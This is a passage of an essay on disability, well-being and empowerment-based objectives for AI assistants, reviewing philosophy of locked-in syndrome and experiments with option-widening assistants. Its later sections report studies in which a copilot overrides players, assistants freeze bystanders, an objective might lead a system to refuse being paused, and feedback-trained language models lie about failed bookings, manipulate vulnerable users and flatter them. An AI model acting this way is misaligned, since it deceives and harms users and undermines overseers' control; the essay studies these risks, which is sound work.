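Crawley also accuses his critics of inconsistency. Some of them say that losing options does no harm as long as a person has enough left, but also that disability benefits people by giving them options that others lack, such as belonging to the disabled community. If people who already have enough options aren't harmed by losing one, they shouldn't benefit from gaining one either.

Campbell, Stramondo and Wasserman (2021), in *How to (Consistently) Reject the Options Argument*, deny that their view is inconsistent. One way to avoid inconsistency is to argue conditionally, without deciding whether surplus options matter. If they do, the options that disability adds must be counted too, and if they don't, the options argument fails at its second premise. This doesn't fully answer Crawley, who can accept the first point and reply that disability removes many more options than it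 adds.

Campbell and colleagues also suggest that the argument relies on a double standard. Marriage, parenthood and life in a small village all close off options, but nobody infers from this alone that they are likely to be bad for people. This seems a fair objection to the general argument, but it has less force for locked-in syndrome, which, unlike these examples, prevents people from speaking.

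### Having no spare

Philosophers who favor the many-routes reply can still accept that disability does a smaller kind of harm, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes as a loss of welfare security. Someone with fewer routes to a good may need more effort or luck to get it, and is more likely to lose it altogether.

Suppose a person has several ways to find good company, each available on 70% of days, independently of the others. With only one, the person has company on 70% of days. With two, this rises to 91%, and with five, to 99.8%. The first spare is therefore worth much more than the fourth, which is why most people could lose an option or two without noticing.

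Locked-in people's routes to their goals rarely fail independently. Conversation, audiobooks and an hour in the garden may all depend on the same carer, and if that carer is ill, all three become unavailable. Five routes that depend on the same carer provide no more security than a single route. Heitzig and Potham's score for a single moment does not reflect this, because it adds up a person's goals separately and gives the same total whether or not they would fail together. Their long-term formula does better because it penalises periods in which a person can do almost nothing.

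It isn't obvious that needing more effort to do things always makes a life worse. Bauby's book is a greater achievement because he dictated it by blinking one eyelid. But Nicklinson had nothing to achieve by waiting for a carer before he could use the toilet, which was one of the things that made him miserable.

### McMahan's argument from combined disabilities

Jeff McMahan argues that even a single disability is bad for a person. If each disability were neutral, he says, having all of them at once should be neutral too, and nobody could believe that, even about a person living in a society without prejudice. A single disability may seem neutral because other abilities develop to make up for it, as when a blind person comes to rely on sharper hearing. But McMahan thinks each disability has bad effects of its own, which nothing can make up for once the other abilities are also gone. He concludes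 that the bad effects of disabilities largely add up.

The argument is weakest where it moves from one disability to all of them. Losing one kidney does most people little harm because they have a spare. Losing both is fatal without treatment, but that doesn't mean losing the first did half the damage. Disabilities may work the same way. Defenders of the many-routes view say something similar, that a combination of disabilities can be terrible because it closes the last route to some important good, even if each disability would have done little harm by itself.

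Locked-in syndrome is a hard case for both sides. People with the condition are about as close to McMahan's imagined person as anyone who can still be asked how their life is going. McMahan can point out that most of the French respondents rated their lives below the best period before their stroke. But some people with no speech and no limb movement rate their lives as good, so we should be wary of rejecting a claim about an even more extreme case because it seems impossible to believe.

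The two explanations also make different predictions. If the harms add up, each further loss of movement should make life somewhat worse. If what matters is whether any route to a good is left, most losses should make little difference until one closes off a whole good, such as conversation. The surveys are too small to settle the matter, but they fit the second prediction better, because ratings had little relation to movement and a stronger one to speech.

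### Sour grapes

In Aesop's fable, a fox who can't reach the grapes he wants decides that they must be sour. The philosopher Jon Elster used the story to introduce the idea of an adaptive preference, one that a person forms or changes because the alternatives have become unavailable. Some philosophers suspect that disabled people who rate their lives highly have adapted their preferences in this way.

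Elster's objection to the fox's preference is that the fox changed his mind without reflection, simply because the grapes were out of reach. Martha Nussbaum's is that the fox settles for something worse. Suppose a locked-in woman has thought for years about what matters to her and now cares more about her children than about her old career. Elster's objection does not apply to her preference, but Nussbaum's does if the life she now prefers really is worse.

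Amartya Sen, whose capability approach inspired Heitzig and Potham, is willing to accept what disabled people report about their satisfaction, but he thinks these reports count against any theory that defines well-being by such attitudes. Under such a theory, a severely disabled person could be as well off as anyone else, which Sen considers absurd.

As an argument about well-being, this convinces only people who already think severely disabled people must be worse off. It is stronger as an argument about who should get help. A government that allocated help by satisfaction alone would spend less on a cheerful woman who can't leave her flat than on a gloomy man who can go wherever he likes. You can think this policy is wrong without believing the woman is mistaken about how well her life is going.

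Begon (2020), in *Disability, Rationality, and Justice*, distinguishes adaptive preferences that are a bad guide to a person's own interests from those that are a bad guide only to what justice requires. The woman in the flat may have stopped wanting to go out and be quite content. Her landlord may still owe her a ramp, and we can say this without calling her irrational.

### Does adapting make a life better?

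Whether adaptation makes a life better depends partly on the theory of well-being and partly on what "adaptation" means. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy distinguishes learning new skills from changing one's goals and from getting used to unpleasant things. A new skill can improve a life on almost any theory. For a hedonist, getting used to discomfort is an improvement because the person feels less of it. On a desire-fulfilment theory, replacing a hopeless goal with a reachable one is also an improvement. Objective-list theories give less weight to both changes, though most of them count happiness as a good.

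Graham uses the example of a child who wants to eat ice cream every day as an adult. If the adult no longer wants this, going without it is no loss. Similarly, a locked-in man who once wished to run marathons, but no longer does, needn't be worse off now because he can't. Objective-list theorists can reply that running a marathon, unlike eating ice cream, is a real achievement.

Adaptation also weakens the argument from lost options. If people came to want only what they could still get, a disabled person's remaining options would suit them perfectly, and Crawley's point about personal taste would fail. Crawley replies that nobody adapts that completely. Some quadriplegic people, for example, still want to move around unaided. But if they still want what they've lost, it is harder to argue that they have stopped wanting what they can't have. Someone who holds a desire-fulfilment theory therefore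 can't rely heavily on both arguments at once. An objective-list theorist can, because on that view an option may be valuable even if the person has stopped wanting it.

### Who decides whether the grapes are sour?

Elizabeth Barnes argues that dismissing disabled people's testimony as adaptive assumes what it is supposed to prove. In the fable of the sour grapes, we conclude that the fox is fooling himself because we assume the grapes are sweet. With disability, people disagree about whether the lost options would make life better. A critic who uses Nussbaum's account to set aside a patient's report therefore needs separate evidence that the patient's life is going badly.

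Household panels record a sharp fall in life satisfaction when people become disabled, but this evidence also consists of disabled people's ratings of their own lives. A critic who relies on the low ratings from the first year has to explain why the same people are less reliable when they give higher ratings three years later. Response shift might explain part of the rise, but the critic would have to show how much.

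An objective list is another possible source of evidence, but Nussbaum's list shows the difficulty of using one. She holds that a person needs all the basic capabilities to flourish, so her original wording about the five senses implied that blind and deaf people could not flourish. From about 2000 she made this and other items more general to recognise how well many disabled people's lives were going.

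This was a sensible change, but Nussbaum made it because she was already convinced that people the list excluded were flourishing, so the list isn't fully independent of the lives it is used to assess. Mobility is also on the list, and a locked-in person moves around only when someone else provides the means. We could read that item broadly too, so that being pushed in a wheelchair counts. Jerome Segal's simpler suggestion is to accept that a life can go very well without one or more of the items. The list then sets no clear minimum, so we can't use it to show that a locked-in person falls below one.

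Disabled people can supply some evidence without rating anything. Connie Panzarino, who was mostly paralysed and needed an assistant to reposition her every 20 minutes, described running a therapy practice, painting by mouth and taking her blender out to dinner with friends. Other people can check most of that. She could speak and had far more control than most locked-in people, but locked-in people have produced similar evidence, including several books.

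Stramondo (2021), in *Bioethics, Adaptive Preferences, and Judging the Quality of a Life with Disability*, argues that neither Elster's kind of account nor Nussbaum's supports a blanket claim that disabled people's self-assessments are distorted. Stramondo applies this argument to disability advocates as well as their opponents. It would be just as wrong to assume that every locked-in patient who wants to die does so only because of poor care. Nicklinson's account of his misery should be taken as seriously as a contented patient's account of happiness.

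The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy recommends using the same test for disability as for other big changes, such as emigrating or having a child. Parents adapt their preferences a great deal, but we don't usually tell them they are wrong to be glad they had children. *‘You Say You’re Happy, but…’* (Goering 2008) goes a little further and asks bioethicists to start by believing what disabled people say about their lives.

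Trusting people's own reports of their well-being seems the right place to start, although individual reports may still be doubtful. Some people may exaggerate how well they are doing because they expect others to discount their answer, or because they are tired of pity. Moderate exaggeration wouldn't matter much for the gravest decisions. Graham points out that even if some disabled people overrate their lives, it is very unlikely that someone who reports a good life would be better off dead.

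### Shepherd and control over one's situation

Joshua Shepherd accepts most of this but still thinks locked-in syndrome is bad for people. He agrees that blindness, deafness and the loss of a limb are "mere differences", a term he takes from Barnes, because they don't leave people significantly worse off apart from the effects of prejudice and poor care. A fulfilled Chicago fireman and a fulfilled Paris actress may not have exactly equally good lives, but if it would be reasonable to prefer either, Shepherd treats the difference as neutral. He doesn't think the difference locked-in syndrome makes is neutral in this sense, and he classes it as a "bad difference".

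Shepherd thinks the two groups differ mainly in how much control they have over their situation, meaning their ability to seek out good experiences and avoid bad ones, direct their own thoughts, and carry out their plans in the world. Control comes in degrees, and help from carers and devices counts towards it. He doesn't claim that it explains every case. Long-standing chronic pain, for example, can be bad for people who have plenty of control.

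Shepherd argues that control over one's own mind matters more than control over one's body. He compares locked-in patients with people in a minimally conscious state, whose brain injuries leave them with only limited awareness. Both groups can do very little physically, but he thinks locked-in people are much better off because they keep their memory, imagination and ability to reason.

Another of his examples is akinetic mutism, in which people lose the motivation to act. Some can play cards if someone prompts them, but otherwise lie for hours doing nothing. Empowerment would give such a person a nearly normal score, because it measures what someone's actions could achieve, however unlikely the person is to act. Heitzig and Potham's measure could give a much lower score if its model of behaviour included the lack of motivation.

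Shepherd takes his evidence about locked-in syndrome mostly from the French survey. By his count, about 16 of the 47 "happy" respondents chose 0 or +1, and only five of all 65 respondents chose +5. He also notes that happy respondents were more likely to say that they moved around their community as they felt necessary, took part in recreation as they wanted, and could deal with life events as they happened.

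The low ratings are good evidence of a loss, but the answers about recreation and mobility are weaker evidence that control explains it. Agreement with a statement that includes "as I want to" depends on what the person wants, so someone who has lost interest in going out can agree, and so can someone who goes out every day. Unhappy people may also answer every question more negatively. Shepherd adds that pain and anxiety themselves reduce a person's control. That is plausible, but if all suffering counts as a loss of control, it is hard to imagine what evidence could prove him wrong.

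He also cites the later survey by Rousseau and colleagues as showing that electronic communication devices and powered wheelchairs made a positive difference. The wheelchair result is consistent with this, but patients with electronic devices gave lower ratings than those without.

Brain imaging gives some support to the idea that a rich mental life can survive without any control over the body. Graham describes a patient who had been unresponsive for 16 years. While a short, suspenseful film played, the patient's brain activity closely resembled that of healthy viewers, which suggests that the patient was following the plot. This is evidence of experience more than of control. Patients who imagine playing tennis when asked, and stop when told to relax, come closer to showing the control that Shepherd has in mind.

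In a footnote, Shepherd concedes that locked-in syndrome might be a mere difference in an ideal society. Because help from carers and devices counts as part of a person's control, the condition could be a mere difference for one person but not for another with identical paralysis, depending on who looks after them.

### What an option-counting objective has to assume

An objective that treats capacity as well-being itself needs a much stronger premise than Crawley's claim that losing *valuable* options tends to be bad for people. Heitzig and Potham's formula counts all possible goals equally, including those that nobody would miss. To turn it into an account of well-being, a designer would have to show that every lost option makes a person worse off and that there is one correct way to count options. The objections refute both claims. Patients' good ratings would also have to be mistaken,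 which the argument from adaptive preferences can't establish by itself.

Using the measure as a proxy requires only the weaker premise that options are a means to other goods. Crawley's points about taste and timing support a premise of this kind, and so does welfare security. Choosing the goals remains difficult. Campbell, Sven Nyholm and Jennifer Walter argue that many impairments are compatible with achievement, happiness, knowledge and rewarding relationships. If a designer used just those four goods as the goals, anyone who could reliably reach all of them would score 2 bits, whether or not they could walk. A locked-in patient who could reach each of them only 70% of the time would score 0.97 bits (with ζ = 2 and ignoring delay). The gap would reflect how insecure the patient's access to these goods was, and access to a thousand extra songs through an eye tracker wouldn't hide it.

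But a list like this loses much of the appeal of counting options. Somebody has to decide which goods belong on it and how to tell whether a patient has achieved happiness or a rewarding relationship, and that is hard to tell without asking the patient.

A safeguard that stops an AI system from taking abilities away can be justified without the arguments about lost options or adapted preferences. Barnes thinks that disability is a mere difference, but she still gives reasons not to cause it: it interferes in someone's life without consent, the person may hate it, and the change is hard even for people who later adapt. These reasons would apply to a robot that disabled a contented person who was sure to adapt.

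Guy Kahane and Julian Savulescu object that the same reasons count equally against *removing* a disability without consent. They find this implausible, especially for a fetus, which can't consent. It is much easier to accept for an adult who can blink yes or no. A safeguard built on Barnes's reasons would therefore let people refuse new options as well as give up old ones. An AI system that followed it would not give an eye tracker to the locked-in man who didn't want one.

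## Experiments with AI assistants that widen people's options

Several research groups have trained AI assistants to raise a person's empowerment, at first in simple games and later in computer programming. These settings are very different from the care of a locked-in patient, but the experiments show what an assistant does when it tries to raise a person's empowerment score.

### The copilot that hovered

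Du, Tiomkin and colleagues (2020), in *AvE*, ran an early test with human participants. They used Lunar Lander, a difficult video game in which the player fires a main engine and side thrusters to set a craft down between two flags. A copilot program received each of the player's commands and could override it. The copilot couldn't see the flags, but it knew the state of the craft and the player's last 20 commands. It learned by trial and error to maximise

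R = R_task + c × E

R_task is a reward for landing successfully, E is an estimate of the player's empowerment, and c sets how much E counts. Empowerment takes too long to compute exactly during a game, so Du and colleagues estimated it by simulating ten random sequences of commands from the craft's current state and measuring how widely the final positions varied.

Twenty people aged 21 to 49 played 50 rounds with the empowerment copilot and 50 with one trained on R_task alone, without knowing how the two differed. They landed successfully 33% of the time with the empowerment copilot and 17% with the other. They also said the empowerment copilot made parts of the game easier. On a scale from 1 to 7, their agreement that they had enough control averaged 4.7 with the empowerment copilot and 3.6 with the other, but this difference was not significant after correcting for the number of survey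 questions (p = 0.175). This is disappointing because the copilot was meant to increase control. One possible reason, based on players' comments, is that it steadied the craft but took away some of their sideways control.

When c was too high, the copilot overrode the player, who wanted to land, and concentrated on hovering. This makes sense given the formula, because a craft in the air can still go to many places and landing gives up those options.

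In a second experiment, four blocks on a grid trapped a simulated person who was trying to reach a goal, and the assistant could move the blocks. One version of the assistant guessed the goal from the person's movements. When it had two possible goals, one of them correct, the person always succeeded, in 2.6 steps on average, compared with 4.8 for the empowerment version. When the true goal was missing from its list, the success rate fell to 55%, while the empowerment version still succeeded every time. The guessing assistant sometimes put a block on the goal, and the person then stood beside it and waited, which gave the assistant no further clue. A locked-in patient could end that deadlock by answering one yes-no question.

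### Would a longer horizon help?

In the discussion below Cannell's essay, Stephen Zhao cited the hovering copilot as evidence that empowerment is not safe to maximise. Cannell replied that the copilot worked well at other values of c, so the problem was only tuning. Cannell also argued that the game is too short to test the theory. If fuel were limited, a crash meant death, and the pilot could live for years after landing, then landing safely would give the most long-term empowerment.

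I think Cannell is right about the lander, but only because landing would give the pilot more options later. Many things people want don't lead to more options. Suppose a locked-in woman wants to spend two hours watching a film with her grandson. Two hours of reduced choice hardly matter over a horizon of years, so the assistant would have little reason to stop her. It would also have no reason to help her. For a permanent decision, such as refusing a ventilator, a longer horizon makes the conflict worse because the assistant counts more years of lost options.

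The problem in the switchboard example from Ruiz-Serra and colleagues also grows with the number of moves. Over T moves, the useless switches give the person 3T bits, while access to the four real goals gives only log₂(4T + 1). After 100 moves, the switches give 300 bits and the goals give about 8.6. Cannell could fairly object that nothing more happens in this model once the person reaches a goal, whereas in life one achievement often leads to another. But then the argument depends on what follows each goal, and a longer horizon is not enough by itself.

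The point about tuning has a different weakness. Du and colleagues chose c = 0.001 by trying values from 0.00001 to 10 with simulated pilots and comparing how often the pilots landed. They could do this because they knew pilots want to land. To tune an assistant for a patient in the same way, someone would first have to ask the patient what counts as success.

### Estimating empowerment from experience

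Simulating random actions works poorly in complicated surroundings. Myers, Ellis and colleagues (2024), in *Learning to Assist Humans without Inferring Rewards*, instead estimate a person's influence from recorded experience, in roughly these steps:

1. The computer records a situation, what the person and the assistant did, and the state of the world at some randomly chosen later time.
2. A neural network learns to pick the true later state out of a set of alternatives, using the situation and both actions.
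3. A second network learns to do the same without the person's action.
4. The assistant's reward is the difference between the two networks' results, which estimates log [P(later state | situation and person's action) / P(later state | situation)].

Suppose a patient blinks twice on half of all afternoons, and a carer opens the window on those afternoons only. On those afternoons the ratio is 1 / 0.5 = 2, so the reward is 1 bit. If the carer opens the window every afternoon whatever the patient does, the ratio is 1 and the reward is zero. Whether the patient likes fresh air does not affect either result.

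Myers and colleagues call this quantity effective empowerment because it uses the person's actual behaviour, while ordinary empowerment uses the best possible mixture of actions. Using actual behaviour makes the quantity easier to estimate but gives odd results for people with settled habits. If a patient asks for the same record every evening and always gets it, her request is completely predictable, so fulfilling it adds nothing to the assistant's score. Ordinary empowerment would at least count the other records she could have asked for.

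Myers and colleagues also prove something close to Cannell's claim about long horizons. If the horizon is long enough, then

√(effective empowerment) ≤ (β / e) × average reward

The average reward measures how well people achieve their own goals, β measures how reliably they choose better actions, and e is about 2.718. An assistant that raises effective empowerment therefore raises a guaranteed minimum for the average reward.

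The proof depends on two strong assumptions. The first is that every outcome is equally popular among the people the assistant might serve, so wanting a light to flicker is as common as wanting to talk to one's children. The second is that a person with unlimited time could reach any state of the world, which is hard to reconcile with permanent paralysis or death. Even if both assumptions held, the result concerns an average over possible goals and guarantees nothing for a particular patient.

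The experiments used only simulated people. On a grid with two blocks, the new method and Du and colleagues' method ended up doing about equally well. With more blocks, the new method did much better, and the older one did worse than an assistant that acted at random. Myers and colleagues then tested the cooking game Overcooked, using a program that imitates human players in place of a human cook. In the most cramped kitchen, the cook and assistant together scored 91 when the assistant used empowerment, 69 when it acted at random, and 39 when it tried to infer the cook's reward. The empowerment assistant also had the highest score in the other two kitchens. But the assistant that inferred rewards was never clearly better than a random one, so outscoring it doesn't show that empowerment works better than competently inferring what someone wants.

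Myers and colleagues acknowledge that their experiments lacked human participants. They also warn that empowerment can conflict with a person's goals. For example, a couple may have fewer holiday options after having a child, but an assistant shouldn't discourage them from having one.

### Patient and caregiver in the same house

These assistants each had only one person to help, but most locked-in people who live at home live with someone else. In *When Empowerment Disempowers*, Yang, Cakmak and Kleiman-Weiner (2025) put two simulated people on a small grid and trained an assistant to raise the empowerment of one of them, the user. The other person often lost both reward and influence over the surroundings. A revised version, *When Assisting One Disempowers Another* (2025), compares this assistant with one that infers the user's goal. The table gives the share of 100 random layouts in which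 the other person lost empowerment.

| What the assistant could do | Trained on user's empowerment | Trained to infer user's goal |
|---|---|---|
| Push boxes next to it | 43% | 49% |
| Push and pull boxes next to it | 56% | 61% |
| Move any box | 31% | 58% |
| Move any box and freeze the second person | 27% | 96% |

Assistants that infer goals can therefore harm bystanders too, and they did far more harm than empowerment assistants when the assistant had the most power. Yang and colleagues suspect that the goal-inferring assistant treated the second person's movements as noise and froze that person to remove the noise.

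These percentages don't measure how often the problem would occur in real homes. The grids had only 25 squares, and the procedure for generating them put boxes around the user at the start. Yang and colleagues also measured losses against an assistant that acted at random. In one layout, the second person began trapped in a corner by a box, and the trained assistant didn't move it because doing so did nothing for the user. A random assistant would sometimes have moved it by accident.

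Still, similar trouble could arise at home. Suppose a woman gets a robot to help her care for her locked-in husband. If the robot's objective includes only her options, it might leave a trolley where she can easily reach it but where it blocks his view of the alphabet board. That would be slightly more convenient for her, but it would take away nearly everything he can do. Yang and colleagues mention a similar case, in which a nurse's robot gets in a patient's way.

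If the robot serves the husband instead, his wife becomes the bystander. The formulas count her help as part of his capacity, so the robot could raise his score simply by calling her back whenever she leaves the room. He might hate this, since many patients already worry about being a burden. The simulated bystanders didn't change their behaviour in response to the assistant. His wife could complain or switch the robot off, but he could complain only if somebody was watching his eyes.

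Yang and colleagues also tested an assistant whose objective added the two people's empowerment together. In 106 of 110 further layouts, the ordinary assistant had reduced the second person's empowerment. The joint objective increased that person's empowerment in 52% of those 106 and made no significant difference in the rest, but the user's reward fell. A simple sum would also be dangerous for a locked-in man, because it would allow the robot to take his last bit of empowerment if his wife gained two bits, a trade that Heitzig and Potham's total would rule out.

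### A coding assistant that stops early

In the most practical experiment so far, Ellis, Myers and colleagues (2025) trained language models to suggest code as a person types (*Training LLM Agents to Empower Humans*). They reasoned that people have little influence over a program while typing its predictable parts, so the assistant should write those parts and stop at the next real decision.

To create training examples, they cut existing programs at random points and had a language model estimate how predictable the next stretch of text was. The assistant learned to produce the longest stretch for which

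−log P(stretch | text so far) < η

A higher threshold η allows longer and less predictable suggestions. A good helper with an alphabet board similarly finishes an obvious word but lets the patient choose the next one.

In one study, 18 people each worked on a Python problem alone and then for 15 minutes with each of two assistants, in random order. Fourteen of them (78%) said they would enjoy using the empowerment assistant more. The published p-value of 0.015 matches a one-sided test, and a two-sided test would give about 0.03. Eleven found its suggestions more relevant, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

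Participants preferred the assistant meant to widen their options, and they accepted 8.1% of its suggestions, compared with 6.2% of the other assistant's. But it made about 208 suggestions per person, compared with 333, so they accepted fewer of its suggestions overall, about 17 per person compared with 21.

The other assistant was an untrained model whose suggestions were nearly twice as long, so people may simply have liked shorter ones. In a separate test, a language model playing the programmer solved more problems with the empowerment assistant than with assistants trained on fixed or random lengths, which suggests that brevity is not the whole explanation. Ellis and colleagues report the human participants' preferences and editing behaviour, but not whether the participants solved more problems.

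This method also needed some information about what people wanted. Ellis and colleagues picked the value of η for the main study after a pilot in which participants tended to prefer it.

### Nobody asked about well-being

The two human studies measured landings, accepted suggestions and participants' opinions of the assistant. The simulations measured rewards, success at reaching goals and empowerment itself. None of the experiments measured how people rated their lives, and such a rating would have been of little use after an hour of programming.

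Users' preference for an assistant is a poor substitute for measuring its effect on their autonomy. *Who's in Charge?* (2026) examined 1.5 million conversations with the AI model Claude and found that users gave higher approval ratings to conversations with more potential to disempower them. The study defined disempowerment as a distorted view of reality, or judgements and actions that don't fit a person's own values, which is different from having fewer options. Fewer than one conversation in a thousand had severe potential for disempowerment. Still, the result shows that people can approve of an assistant that is bad for their autonomy, and the study recommends interviewing users about how empowered they feel.

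Neither human study mentions disabled participants, although Du and colleagues suggest prosthetics and elder care as applications. Disabled people have tested other robots that share control with the user. In *Adaptive Control in Assistive Application* (Goldau, Pascher and colleagues, 2024), 24 people with limited arm movement used an assistive robot in 81 trials, with high success rates on all three input devices. That robot was not designed to maximise empowerment. In *Eye-tracking-Driven Shared Control for Robotic Arms* (2025), people with severe motor impairments answered a survey, but the people who used the physical robot had no such impairments.

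Results from able-bodied users may not apply to people with locked-in syndrome. *Human-Centered Shared Autonomy for Motor Planning, Learning, and Control Applications* (2025) notes that the control signals available to people with motor impairments are slow, noisy and tiring to produce, and that a robot that infers the wrong goal can leave its user feeling disempowered. A Lunar Lander player can issue 20 commands in seconds and correct a bad override immediately, but a patient who communicates by blinking might need several minutes to issue as many, and every override would waste some of that effort.

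We therefore don't know whether an empowerment assistant would improve a locked-in person's life, whether people who have adapted to paralysis would want the extra options, or how it would affect their carers. Heitzig and Potham call for tests with human subjects, but not specifically with disabled people.

### A trial at home

Researchers could compare two assistants in the homes of people with little or no movement who already use an eye tracker. Both assistants would suggest words, arrange menus, send messages and control the lights and television. One would try to maximise the patient's goal-attainment power, while the other would do only what the patient had asked for, at the time or in standing instructions. Each patient would use both for two months, in random order, with a month on their usual system before each.

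Patients would rate their lives on ACSA every week using eye movements, with no relative in the room. Carers would rate their own lives separately. At the end, patients would choose which assistant to keep, if either.

The researchers would also have to check that the first assistant really did increase what patients could achieve. Ruiz-Serra and colleagues provide a measure that needs only two numbers from the assistant's records:

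d = p log₂(p / q) + (1 − p) log₂[(1 − p) / (1 − q)]

Here p is how often patients get what they are trying to get, and q is how often they would get it by chance. If a patient wants one of 32 equally likely items, gets it 90% of the time and otherwise gets nothing, then p is 0.9, q is about 0.028 and d is 4.2 bits, out of a possible 5. Someone would have to ask the patient afterwards which item they had wanted. The researchers should report p as well, because d can also be high when patients get what they want less often than they would by chance.

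If capacity is a good proxy for well-being, patients' ratings should rise most where the assistant adds most to what they can achieve. If their options grow without a rise in their ratings, capacity looks like a poor proxy, at least for people who can already communicate. If the patient's options grow while the carer's ratings fall, Yang and colleagues' problem will have occurred in a real home.

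About 20 patients would be enough to detect a difference of 1.5 points on ACSA, and about 40 to detect a difference of one point. This assumes a standard deviation of 3 points, as in the French follow-up, and a correlation of 0.7 between a patient's ratings in the two periods. These numbers look achievable because Goldau and colleagues had 24 participants, although theirs were less severely paralysed. Running the trial at home would be harder. *Bimanual High-Density EMG Control for In-Home Mobile Manipulation by Users with Quadriplegia* (2026) notes that relatively few systems for robotic manipulation have been used repeatedly in homes. Starting with software and room controls would avoid some of that difficulty.

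The patient would need a call button and an off switch that the assistant can't affect. *Model-Based Soft Maximization of Suitable Metrics of Long-Term Human Power* lists occasionally refusing to be paused as one of the behaviours its objective might produce. Two months may also be too short for someone to get used to new abilities or tire of them, so the researchers should continue collecting ratings for at least a year from everyone who keeps an assistant.

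## Objectives built on people's own assessments

In the trial just described, patients' own ratings would decide which assistant did better. A designer could also have the assistant maximise those ratings directly. A contented locked-in patient would then get a high score, and the designer wouldn't have to settle how to count options. But this objective is dangerous too, because people adapt, and their ratings can recover even when their lost abilities don't.

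### Seven, four, seven

In an invented example, a healthy woman rates her life at 7 out of 10. A system's action leaves her paralysed, and her rating falls to 4. Two years later her rating is back at 7, but the number of outcomes she can bring about has fallen from 1,024 to two, or from 10 bits to 1.

An objective that compares only her first and last ratings shows no loss, but one that counts options shows a loss of 9 bits, which never shrinks however well she adapts.

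The obvious fix is to count the temporary drop in her rating. If her rating climbs back in a straight line, she loses an average of 1.5 points over the two years, or 3 point-years in total. A system that adds up all her ratings would therefore get a higher total by leaving her alone. But the loss stays at 3 point-years however long she lives, which over 20 years is only 0.15 points a year. If disabling her raised one other person's rating by 0.2 points for those 20 years, the combined total would be higher than if she were left alone. Her own total would also be higher if she became slightly easier to please and settled at 7.2, because the extra 0.2 points would make up for the drop about 17 years after she was disabled.

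Real people usually recover less completely. Most of the household panels showed a lasting fall in satisfaction, so a system that added up real ratings would normally record some permanent harm. The worrying exception is an ability that someone has never had. In one study mentioned above, people born with disabilities were slightly more satisfied than people who acquired them later. A system that stopped a child from ever learning to walk might cause no drop in the child's ratings.

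Asking people to compare their lives with life without their condition would reveal some of the loss that their ratings miss. The dialysis patients whose mood was close to that of healthy people still thought they would feel better without kidney failure. The woman could rate her life at 7 and still say that she would much rather be able to walk. But some people come to see their paralysis as a good thing, and their answers would show no loss either.

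### Whose rating counts?

*AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (Carroll, Foote and colleagues, 2024) gives a general model of this problem. In the model, a person's "cognitive state" covers their preferences, beliefs and emotions, and determines how they rate what happens. The AI's actions can change this state, so the designer has to decide which state's ratings count. The paper compares eight ways of deciding.

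Applying them to the woman takes one more invented number. Before the loss, she would have rated a paralysed life at 2.

One option is to rate each moment by how she feels at the time, which gives the loss of 3 point-years. Carroll and colleagues prove that this can go badly wrong in a simple case where a person has two possible states and can't return to the first. If the average rating after the change would be higher than the best the system could achieve without it, a system that plans far enough ahead will always have an incentive to cause the change. A recovery to 7.2 meets this condition, but a recovery to exactly 7 doesn't.

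If her final self rates everything, even the two-year dip can disappear, because she may look back on those bad years as worthwhile. If her initial self rates everything, paralysis counts as a loss of 5 points every year for life, and the system leaves her alone. However, as with Cannell's appeal to the earlier self, the same rule would bind a contented stroke patient to what he had wanted while healthy.

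A more promising option is to judge each moment by the views the person would have had by then if the system had done nothing. A stroke patient would have adapted anyway, so the system should go by his adapted view. The healthy woman would have stayed healthy, so it should go by her healthy view and count the full 5 points a year. This rule gets both cases right, but it gives the system no credit for improving anyone's outlook. If a patient refuses treatment because of a depression that only the system could lift, the system must still go by his depressed view. Someone also has to estimate what he would have thought without a system that may have been in his home for years.

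Carroll and colleagues suggest that a system act only in ways that every self the person could become would rate at least as highly as inaction. The healthy woman's objection is then enough to protect her. But the rule also gives every other possible self a veto. If a patient wants resuscitation now but could become depressed and regret it, the system would have to let him die.

The remaining three options are no better. A ban on any change to people's views could rule out a speech device that made a patient more hopeful. A system that looked only one step ahead would spare the woman because of the dip, but it would also avoid a painful week of rehabilitation. A designer could declare one state's ratings correct, but would have to know which state to choose. Carroll and colleagues conclude that all eight options either risk unwanted influence or make the system too cautious to be much use.

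### What happens when models train on approval

Training a chatbot on ratings that people give after reading its answers is close to letting the final self decide. Experiments with chatbots show what models learn to do to get good ratings, though they can't show whether a system would disable anyone.

*On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback* (Williams, Carroll and colleagues, 2024) describes an early experiment that trained small language models on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings from simulated users. Each model held many conversations, learned from the ones with especially good or bad ratings, and repeated the process. In one setting, the model tried to book a trip and the booking tool failed. Users disliked hearing about errors, so the model learned to say the booking had succeeded. When the researchers used a second model to remove harmful conversations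 from the training data, the model stopped lying but learned to talk users out of travelling.

In a therapy-like setting, only 2% of the simulated users rewarded harmful advice. The model learned to recognise those users and encourage their destructive habits, while treating everyone else properly. Adding safety examples to the training data barely reduced this behaviour, even when they made up three-quarters of it.

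The setting closest to the paralysed woman's case involved users who were unsure whether to do something harmful, such as take up smoking. Those who went ahead enjoyed it and gave better ratings afterwards, so the model learned to raise later ratings by pushing users towards the harmful choice. Williams and colleagues admit that this set-up is unrealistic, and the conversations lasted only two turns. When they tried up to ten turns, training became unstable and the harm didn't increase much. So their results don't show that a model would accept two years of bad ratings for the sake of better ones later.

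*Who's in Charge?* provides less dramatic evidence from real users, based on more than 500,000 conversations that people had rated between late 2024 and late 2025. Approval was above average when users showed signs of having adopted a false belief because of the AI. It was well below average when they had acted on the AI's advice or sent a message it had drafted in ways that went against their own values, often because they regretted it. The ratings therefore reflected harms people noticed but missed one that changed how they saw things. A person who has adapted to a disability needn't believe anything false, but their rating could miss the loss for a similar reason.

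In *Mind the Accuracy-Approval Gap*, Naveed and Fain (2026) randomly assigned 398 people to versions of the same model with different instructions. On a test where a simulated user kept pushing wrong answers, the version told to put accuracy first was right 82% of the time, against 60% for the ordinary version and 9% for the most flattering one. Yet people who discussed politics or drafted emails with the accurate version found it less respectful and less satisfying than the others. The emails were about equally good with every version, so they weren't obviously turning down better help and may just have disliked being contradicted.

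*A Rational Analysis of the Effects of Sycophantic AI* (2026) describes similar findings, in which users rated flattering answers higher in quality and were more willing to use the system again. It is less clear how much of the flattery comes from training on approval. *Locating Sycophancy Across Training Stages in Open Language Models* (2026) cites a formal result that optimising a learned reward can amplify biases in people's ratings. It also cites conflicting evidence on whether models flatter users before that optimisation. *From Preference Data to Personalization* (2026) cites a study that found a lot of flattery in the chat logs of people who had suffered psychological harm, but the logs alone can't show that the flattery caused the harm.

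### Six objectives and three people

Several proposals combine people's options with their own views. The table compares four of them with the two pure objectives.

| What guides the system | Contented locked-in patient | Patient who refuses resuscitation | Healthy person it could disable |
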